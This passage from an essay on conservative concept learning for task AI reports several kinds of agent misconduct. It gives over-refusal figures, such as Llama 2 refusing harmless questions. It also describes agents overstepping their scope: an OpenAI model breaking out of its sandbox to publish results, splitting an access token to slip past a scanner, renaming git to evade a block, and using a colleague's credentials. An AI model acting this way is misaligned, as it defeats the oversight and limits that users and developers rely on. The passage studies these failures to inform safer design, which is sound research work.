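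People also become less attentive over time. New users let Claude Code run without approving any of its actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so some were probably still watching. According to Ji and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that users approve 93 per cent of permission requests, so an agent that asks more often may only get more approvals.

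### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues, offers an explanation for why models guess. Most of the well-known tests it reviews give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Guessing scores better on average however unsure the model is, so developers who choose among models by these scores end up choosing the ones that guess.

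They propose stating a confidence level *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, a guess is worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 75 per cent, a wrong answer costs three points, so a model that is 60 per cent sure expects to lose 0.6 points by guessing and does better to abstain. This is the threshold for caution again, with the advantage that the model knows what it is.

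OpenAI illustrated the argument with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly every question, getting 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. GPT-5 Thinking Mini declined to answer 52 per cent, got 22 per cent right and got 26 per cent wrong. The older model is two points ahead under ordinary scoring, which counts only correct answers, but would be 47 points behind if each error lost a point.

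Later models have not all changed in the same way. In November 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a test that deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place because it answered the most questions correctly, but when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining 88 per cent of the time.

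Agents face the same incentive, because a test that scores only finished jobs gives them no credit for stopping to ask. Even Huang and colleagues have to count a job as unfinished when an agent is sensibly waiting for a reply. Ji and colleagues suspect that rewarding completion in training causes the bias towards action they measured. They recommend rewarding a model for asking when the object or the scope is unclear and for acting when both are clear.

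### The price of refusing too much

Rewarding caution can also make models too cautious. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed this in 2023 with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of them outright. Its refusals depended on the wording of the questions, much as the tank classifier's answers in the story depended on the weather.

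More recent refusal rates are much lower where developers have focused on one narrow danger. In early 2025, Anthropic described filters that screen a model's conversations for help with chemical and similar weapons. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. For a successor system in 2026, the company reported a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent in ordinary traffic.

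These filters specify what is forbidden, and designers can test them on an enormous supply of harmless requests, whereas a conservative concept specifies what is allowed and excludes everything unfamiliar. The filters' small burden on users is therefore weak evidence of how much a conservative agent would burden them. Agents burden users mostly by interrupting them, so the needless questions from Llama and GPT-5.2 are a better guide than refusals.

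### Going past the user's authority

Agents sometimes work around an obstacle that a cautious system would treat as a reason to stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Staff asked it to improve a public benchmark for training small language models and to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's own instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to cut it off from the outside, and then published its results.

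In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password, in its command. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while the program ran, and openly stated that it did this to get past the scanner. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the outcome is not. Conservative planning has the same weakness when each step is familiar.

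OpenAI suspended internal access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents and added a monitor that watches entire sessions and can pause them to alert the user, which the model had failed to do itself. It then restored limited access, and in July it reported no serious circumvention since. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

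*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) collects similar observations that other developers have published. When a safeguard blocked the version-control command git, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 gave the command another name and ran it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job that its user had only asked it to keep alive. Moonshot AI warned that its Kimi K3 can be excessively proactive when the user's intent is ambiguous, and suspected that the model's training on long tasks was the cause.

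Developers find such cases by monitoring private traffic, which outsiders cannot see. Lim and Neo instead took 100 real programming sessions from a public collection, cut each one at a natural point and had another model play the user from there. In one scenario, the simulated user only asked questions, such as why a program was slow. Kimi K3 still changed files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. Some of these changes affected only comments or documentation, which a human checker did not count as overstepping. In another scenario, the agent's own credentials failed, but a colleague's were in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's credentials in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, though in some sessions they never came across them.

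Stating the authorised scope in the prompt can greatly reduce how often an agent takes unrequested actions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a test of about 7,500 runs on harmless tasks. Claude Code took unrequested actions in 17.1 per cent of runs when the prompt did not state the scope, and in none when it did. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) argues that stating the scope spoils this kind of test, because the agent then only has to match its actions to the text instead of inferring where its job ends. For users, stating the scope is an easy precaution if they can think of the limits in advance.

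### Values learned from text

In the 2010s, people writing about task AI usually pictured a system that would learn what humans care about from whatever its designers showed it. Language models learn a great deal about human values from ordinary text before anyone gives them a task. A current model can explain why giving people heroin is a bad way to make them smile. It would also be unlikely to ask about wind patterns before asking whether happy-looking people need brains, which Soares worried a system that queries every open dimension might do.

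In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 LessWrong post, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to being a function that rates outcomes roughly as people would. In his reading, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares had presented people's inability to specify such a function as a central difficulty. Barnett argued that GPT-4 could judge a situation described to it about as sensibly as an ordinary person, and that it usually took requests in the intended sense. He concluded that one part of the alignment problem, writing human values down in a form that people can consult, had turned out easier than these writers had suggested. He did not claim that this solved alignment, or that anyone had predicted that powerful AI would fail to understand people.

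Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had missed a step. MIRI had always expected a capable system to learn what people value, as one more fact about the world. The difficulty was making that knowledge determine the system's goals. Soares made the same point in 2015 with a comparison to contraceptives. The fine-tuning experiments on emergent misalignment partly support it, since a few thousand examples made a model hostile without any sign that it had forgotten what people consider wrong.

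The two positions are compatible. If Barnett is right, a task AI could use its knowledge of values to suggest sensible candidate concepts and choose questions worth asking. If Yudkowsky is right, it might have that knowledge and still not ask. In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro noticed a risk and decided to go ahead anyway, reasoning that "switching accounts might be risky. Let me just try switching accounts."

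Some failures take other forms. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. An agent may also know a lot about people in general but nothing about what this particular user has authorised, which it can't learn by reading more.

One of Lim and Neo's experiments helps to separate these explanations. The agent had to change a file that turned out to be read-only. Each of the three models tried to get round the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. That is not clearly disobedience, since a programmer might also take the setting for a mistake and correct it. Lim and Neo then added a written rule to the project's instructions that nobody may edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, so they had lacked information. Kimi K3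 still tried in 13 sessions. In one, it acknowledged the rule as "a hard constraint from the project", concluded that it needed to work around it, and tried several ways to do so.

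## Where value knowledge is still needed

In Lim and Neo's last experiment, a written rule stopped two of the three models, but someone had to think of that rule. Conservative concept learning aims to spare designers such work. People must still make choices that the examples cannot settle, and these choices depend on what people care about.

### Features and similarity

A conservative boundary stays close to the examples, so the system needs a measure of closeness. Suppose one new burrito weighs 40 grams more than any example, and another has an ordinary weight but contains a tenth of a milligram of botulinum toxin, roughly a lethal dose. If the system adds up the differences in grams, the heavy burrito is 400,000 times as far from the examples as the poisoned one. A boundary that admits the heavy burrito can exclude the poisoned one only if the measure weights a gram of toxin more than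 400,000 times as heavily as a gram of filling. The system can't learn that weight from the examples, because none of them contains any toxin, but someone who knows that the toxin kills people could set it.

Designers could avoid this judgement by having the system compare the amount of each substance with its usual variation in the examples, but the user would then go without food more often. The examples contain no toxin, so any amount of it would fall far outside their range. So would a pinch of saffron or a trace of ink from a new brand of wrapping paper, and the system would reject all three burritos.

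Arbital's *Value-laden* uses that term for a category that nobody could identify reliably without knowing a lot about human goals. Suppose a cancer cure raises a thyroid hormone by 5 per cent. That probably doesn't matter. If it raises serotonin by 5 per cent and changes the patient's mood, most people would think that does matter. A system could predict both changes perfectly and still not know which one is important. Yudkowsky therefore prefers a wider category that is easier to describe, just as a library of every possible book can be described in a few words. He suggests asking for a cure with as few side effects of any kind as possible, and having the system check any that remain with its operator.

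Stuart Armstrong doubts that even "any side effect" means much without human preferences. In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, he points out that every action is irreversible, because of the second law of thermodynamics, and that its consequences spread across the universe at the speed of light. A robot that tries to avoid irreversible changes can leave the vases alone, but it will still disturb the convection currents in the room. Almost everyone would say that the vases matter and the currents don't, but that judgment comes from human preferences.

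Armstrong also imagines developers who announce a low-impact AI that can only answer questions and has four possible outputs. Three turn on a green, red or blue light. The fourth either turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war, and the developers can't remember which. The war is the low-impact choice under a goal that counts a yellow light in that room during that hour as an enormous loss and ignores everything else. No AI can have a low impact by every possible goal, so designers have to decide which goals are reasonable. Armstrong thinks the same is true of corrigibility, meaning a system's openness to correction, and of AIs that only answer questions. He also thinks this decision is much harder than the rest of the problem, an intuition he bases mainly on his own failed attempts.

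Armstrong considers the task "strictly easier" than writing a full account of human values. People disagree enormously about morality, but much less about what a low-impact robot should leave alone. "Don't needlessly smash the vases, but the convection currents are not important" would be good advice in nearly any culture or political party. If he is right, designers don't need to settle moral disputes. But a few examples still may not convey the values people share, because people agree on a great many things that nobody has written down.

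Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed making the choice of features matter less by describing the world with millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI would compare the probability of each combination of values if someone switches it on with the probability if the switch fails, and would be penalized for the largest difference. None of the quantities has to matter to anyone, as long as there are so many that the AI could not seize power without changing some of them. This might stop an AI from taking over the world, but it might not prevent the AI from poisoning one diner, which would barely change such quantities.

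Another option in the paper, which comes closer to what people care about, measures the AI's effect on a large set of utility functions. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI itself, or another superintelligence, could choose a set likely to include everything people may care about. The designers would then be leaving the choice to a system that already understands human values well.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied to Armstrong's post by asking whether he wanted to be 99.9999999 per cent sure of a good result. Shah agreed that designers would have to define the reasonable goals to be that confident. Otherwise, he thought the yellow-light example resembled a no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no method can succeed on every possible problem. He said that programming language designers run into such theorems all the time and still get decent results in most cases. An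 AI that divides the world up sensibly might likewise learn features that make the yellow-light goal absurd, without being told that it is.

Armstrong answered that this was his point, since something still has to define what is reasonable. Shah did not think the definition had to be formal. He thought informal reasoning could justify confidence in a good outcome, though not confidence as high as a billion to one. He was less hopeful about impact measures, which he expected either to miss catastrophes or to stop the AI from doing anything useful.

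Another commenter thought Armstrong was measuring the wrong thing. An AI could limit changes in its *ability* to achieve a goal, instead of changes in how well the goal is currently being met. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applies this idea to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die and a small disturbance can grow over time. The agent pursued its task while preserving its ability to earn one extra reward. The researchers took that reward from a network that had learned to compress what the agent saw during random exploration, rather than choosing it by hand.

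This gives Shah some support, because useful features came from observation alone. The yellow-light goal would still cause trouble, since the AI could avoid yellow lights just as well after a nuclear war. The method depends on goals that require a working world, and most goals learned from ordinary observation probably do. A game is also much simpler than a house. If a network learns to compress the view of a living room, nothing in particular would make it give a vase more weight than the wallpaper.

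Similarity to known examples can also be a poor guide to what needs protection. Arbital describes programmers who teach a system which things are people and must not be harmed. Alice, Bob and Carol are people, rocks and shoes are not, and the system should ask about chimpanzees. The programmers forget to mention a brain that someone has frozen in the hope of reviving it. By many natural measures, the brain is more like a rock than like Alice, so a narrow concept of a person would exclude it and the system would be allowed to destroy it. A narrow concept is cautious when it defines what is permitted, as "safe burrito" does, but dangerous when it defines what is protected, so designers have to know what a concept is for before they decide to make it narrow.

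### Which questions matter

Asking a person can make up for a poor choice of features, but only if the system asks about the right things. Soares imagined a learner that asked about wind and elevation long before it asked about brains, and hoped researchers might find a "compact criterion" for identifying the ambiguities that matter.

The size principle narrows a concept along every feature that the examples share. If someone filmed all the happy people on calm days, it would favour a concept of happiness that requires calm weather. Any preference for features of the brain over features of the weather has to come from the learner's prior.

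Another possible criterion is whether the answer would change what the system does. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) works this out for a robot that has to cross a building and turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. Two others involve moving a box and opening a door, and a fourth involves only opening the door. The robot doesn't know which of these changes its user would mind, so it treats all of them as forbidden until someone says otherwise.

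To decide what to ask about, the robot plans as if everything were allowed and notes which features the best plan would change. It then plans again with every combination of those features forbidden, until it finds no new ones. In this building, it finds the carpet, one door and two boxes. A third box and another door never appear in a best plan, whatever the user allows, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

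If the robot may ask about only a limited number of features, it chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most it could lose by not having asked a different question. Suppose it knows a 20-step route that changes nothing. A route across the carpet would take 4 steps, and a route through the door would take 10. If it asks about the carpet and the answer is no, it may miss the 10 steps the door would have saved. If it asks about the door, it may miss the 16 steps the carpet would have saved. It therefore asks about the carpet. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses the same principle to focus questions on the most important parts of an unknown reward function, though this requires significant computation.

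These methods would stop a burrito maker from asking about mountains, because no sensible way to make a burrito changes a mountain. They help much less with Soares's case. The best unrestricted plan for making smiles fills the world with tiny smiling objects that have no brains, so the test lists brains. But turning a planet into these objects also changes its winds and mountains, so the test would list all three and give no reason to ask about brains first.

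The methods also assume that someone has already written the list of features. Zhang and colleagues' robot can cross the room because the list doesn't include air currents. If it did, every route would need permission to disturb them, and probably the dust and the temperature as well. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by the same researchers, considers a robot that has no plan it knows to be safe. Its algorithm aims to ask about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If air currents are on the list and every plan disturbs them, the robot still has to ask about them. Whoever leaves them off the list is making Armstrong's judgement for the robot.

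This fairly compact test identifies what matters to a plan, but it doesn't identify what matters to people. For that, Soares considered giving the system a model of its operator. A good enough model might already contain the information that people care more about brains than about breezes, and current language models have learned much of this kind of information from text. The difficulty is making the system use it in the right way.

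Soares gives the example of an operator whose friend is in danger. The system could take the friend into hiding, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well and spend the money it saved on improving the operator's life. If the operator believes the report, everything they observe may seem better in the second case. The model therefore has to represent what the operator cares about in the world, not just what they would be pleased to see. Soares adds that any question affects the person who answers it, so designers can't prevent manipulation by forbidding the system to influence its operator at all.

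### What the examples already contain

Someone who gives a system five burritos as examples does not have to list any poisons, which saves a lot of work. But the five are harmless because cooks washed their hands, suppliers checked the meat and a health inspector visited the kitchen. A narrow boundary around the examples benefits from these people's care for health, even though the designers never described it.

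A conservative concept also reproduces the cooks' mistakes. Suppose they simmered all the beans in lead-glazed pots. Every example would then contain a little lead, and a sufficiently narrow concept would treat lead as part of being a burrito. It might reject a lead-free burrito made with steel pots. Narrowing the concept further would make this worse, because it would still include the contaminated burritos while excluding more of the lead-free ones.

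The table follows one order through the method. The system has learned a narrow concept of a burrito, can ask about unclear cases, and must make lunch for a new customer.

| Hazard | Does the narrow concept exclude it? | Would a question catch it? | Who knows what is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beans contain botulinum toxin | Yes, if the features register tiny amounts | The system does not need one | Whoever chose the features |
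| The customer is allergic to cumin, which is in every example | No | Yes, if the system asks new customers about allergies | The customer |
| The system takes the beans from a neighbour's shelf | No, because the burrito is the same | Only if the system keeps track of who owns the beans | The neighbour |
| The customer is having an operation in an hour and should not eat | No | Probably not, because the order is clear and the customer wants it | The surgeon |

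Only the toxin fits the original argument for conservatism. To catch the allergy, the system has to ask the customer, because the tasters had no trouble with cumin. "Safe for everyone" and "safe for the people who tasted it" fit the examples equally well, so a system that records who eats each burrito could notice the ambiguity. But it would have the same reason to ask about shoe size if the new customer had bigger feet than the tasters. Waiters ask about allergies rather than shoe size because they know that allergies can kill people.

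Conservative planning might flag the stolen beans if the system learned from people who bought their ingredients. But cooks routinely take beans from shelves without paying, and this looks the same as theft unless the system represents ownership. Neither conservative concept learning nor conservative planning would catch the problem with serving a customer who is about to have an operation, because the burrito and the cooking are both ordinary and the customer has said clearly what they want. The system would have to know that people often need an empty stomach before an operation, and think to ask whether the customer is having one.

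A correct list of a food's effects would not settle every case either. Arbital notes that "poison" means roughly a substance that harms the person who takes it, and that people disagree about whether vodka is one. A system could know everything alcohol does to the liver and still not know whether this customer wants beef cooked in tequila. It could ask the customer, but a narrow concept learned from a teetotaller's kitchen would exclude the tequila, while one learned in a bar might include it.

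### How much doubt is too much

Even with good features, questions and examples, someone has to decide how sure the system should be before it acts. Let *C* be the cost of refusing a good burrito and *H* the harm of serving a bad one. If the chance that the burrito is bad is *p*, serving it is better than refusing only when

*p* < *C*/(*C* + *H*).

Suppose a missed lunch is a loss of 1 and a poisoning is a loss of 100,000. The system should serve the burrito only if the risk of poisoning is below about 1 in 100,000. If the customer is a stranded hiker who has not eaten for a week, a missed lunch might be a loss of 10,000, and the limit rises to 1 in 11. A 1 per cent risk is therefore too high for the first customer but clearly worth taking for the second, although the burrito and the evidence about it are the same.

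Different mistakes also call for different thresholds. If the only danger is that the burrito is too salty, *H* might be 2, and a risk of one in three would be acceptable. A concept with a single strict boundary holds salt to the same standard as botulinum toxin. To avoid this, designers must sort mistakes by how bad they are.

Low-impact designs contain the same judgement. Armstrong and Levinstein have the AI maximise

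*U* = *u* − *μR*,

where *u* is its score on the task, *R* is the penalty for its impact, and *μ* sets how much the penalty counts. They put an upper limit on *u*, so that the AI can't accept a huge impact in return for a huge gain. Suppose one plan completes the job, with *u* = 1 and *R* = 0.3, and another does half of it, with *u* = 0.5 and *R* = 0.05. The AI completes the job if *μ* is below 2 and does half of it if *μ* is between 2 and 10. Above 10, it does nothing.

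People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about *μ*. Armstrong describes an AI that has good values but is very impatient. It would find any delay intolerable, because thousands of people are dying in agony while it waits for permission. Few people would go that far, but a patient waiting for a cancer drug may well want a less cautious system than a regulator does. In the burrito example, the customer risks being poisoned and the restaurant risks losing sales, so it also matters who sets the threshold.

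The user could state the stakes and leave the calculation to the system. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions on medicine, general knowledge and graduate-level science to six models from 2024. The prompt stated how many points the model would get for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, which always scored zero.

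The models often failed to adjust to the stakes. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so a model could only lose by answering. Yet on the science questions, the models refused only 6 to 42 per cent of the time. When the stakes made even a random guess worthwhile, they still refused some questions. Wu and colleagues then offered the same stakes as a bet with no question to answer, and the models refused the losing bet 93 to 99 per cent of the time. They could do the arithmetic, but often failed to use it when they also had to find the answer and judge how sure they were.

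Splitting the work into three prompts, for the answer, the confidence and the decision whether to answer, helped when the stakes were high. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, the average score per science question rose from −3.47 with a single prompt to −1.31 with three, still below the zero that a model would have scored by refusing every question. The split slightly lowered scores when the stakes were low. One response gave 95 per cent confidence in its answer but argued that the possible loss outweighed the gain, although answering at that confidence was worth 0.55 points on average.

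Newer models may be better at this, and a developer can always put the final calculation into ordinary code. So a threshold is probably the easiest piece of value knowledge to supply, since it takes only a few numbers. But people rarely have those numbers ready, and a developer who doesn't ask for them has to choose them.

### How much value knowledge is enough

Yudkowsky never relied on conservatism alone. Arbital lists it with a measure of impact, a way to detect ambiguity, and *mild optimisation*, which means stopping once the job is done well enough instead of pushing every measure as far as possible. If each of the four safeguards missed one hazard in ten and their failures were independent, all four together would miss one in 10,000. But if they all used the same features, and those features left out toxins, a poisoned burrito would get past all four. Yudkowsky's position depends on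 the safeguards missing different hazards, and on each being simple enough to learn with little value knowledge.

Christiano's approach has the system learn value knowledge from the user. A request to paint all the cars pink is evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. The user would reject a plan with huge side effects, so the system would learn to avoid such plans, along with everything else the user dislikes. He pointed out that researchers have a poor record of hand-coding abilities that a system could learn. Turning the problem into one of learning also makes vague philosophical questions precise, because each one becomes a matter of earning reward in some environment. He might support separate work on the hard parts once it was clear which parts were hard. The approach depends on people judging the steps well, including steps they lack the experience to judge.

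Max Harms, who has argued for making corrigibility an AI's only goal, thinks corrigibility is a fairly simple concept from which conservatism follows, along with obedience, openness about plans, low impact and acceptance of being switched off. Designers would then teach one trait instead of five. He also suspects that an almost corrigible AI would help its makers make it fully corrigible, though he sees reasons to expect the opposite and doesn't know which is more likely. His proposal is vulnerable to misuse, since such an AI would also obey a bad master. It also conflicts with Armstrong's claim that no agent is corrigible in general, only by some human standard of what counts as correction. Harms tried to define corrigibility mathematically and later reported that the attempt had failed.

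A more radical objection came up in a forum discussion about whether to build a task AI or one that pursues what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. One contributor argued that the second might be easier, because an agent's goals may have a short mathematical description, whereas "undesirable" in "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" is very complex to define. They proposed that an AI could find out which programs were running in the world before anyone switched it on, identify the ones that behave like agents and work out their goals. It could not change those goals by tampering with people, because the programs had already run.

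Yudkowsky replied that the problem would indeed be easier if people had a known utility function. But he argued that what people do and say at safe levels of AI gives little evidence about outcomes that only a far more powerful system could bring about, and that such a system could fool the people judging it. He thought people's values were much harder to learn than corrigibility. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued that behaviour alone does not determine someone's goals, even with a preference for simple explanations, because some assumption about what should count as a mistake has to come from outside the data. Others dispute that argument.

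One proposal in the same discussion was to limit an AI, without teaching it what people value, by making it think only about the small volume of space in which it would build a particular machine. Someone objected that building at that scale could release as much waste heat as a nuclear bomb, in which case the heat in the air would matter a great deal. The proposal's defender suggested putting the work in Antarctica, keeping the AI only slightly more capable than people, and watching for waste. Those precautions are easy to describe, but they come from people who already know that heat can harm anyone nearby.

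| Position | What it has to assume | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: conservatism is one safeguard among several | Broad ideas such as "large effect" are easy to learn, and the safeguards fail in different cases | Compare how many examples a learner needs for "large effect" and "harmful effect"; look for hazards that pass every safeguard |
| Christiano: learn what users would approve of | People judge the steps well, and the system extends their judgements correctly | Train on approval of some types of side effect and test on others |
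| Harms: teach corrigibility, and conservatism follows | Corrigibility is one simple trait | Train for corrigibility in a few settings and look for caution in others |
| Forum contributor: an agent's goals may be the simpler concept | People have something close to a utility function, and mathematics can identify it | Apply the method to simple programs with known goals |

Developers could test Christiano's and Harms's positions on current language models. The experiments on emergent misalignment offer some support for Harms's position, because they show that training on a few thousand narrow examples can give a model a broad trait. They don't show that corrigibility is such a trait, and a model that defers to users about code might still ignore them about money.

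Human values are a harder test of the forum contributor's method than simple programs are. Another participant noted that an estimate of human values 5 per cent off everywhere would still lead to a good outcome, whereas one badly wrong in 5 per cent of situations could be disastrous, especially if it rated those situations too highly. A system that looks for the best outcome would tend to choose those overrated situations, and a test on typical cases would probably miss them.
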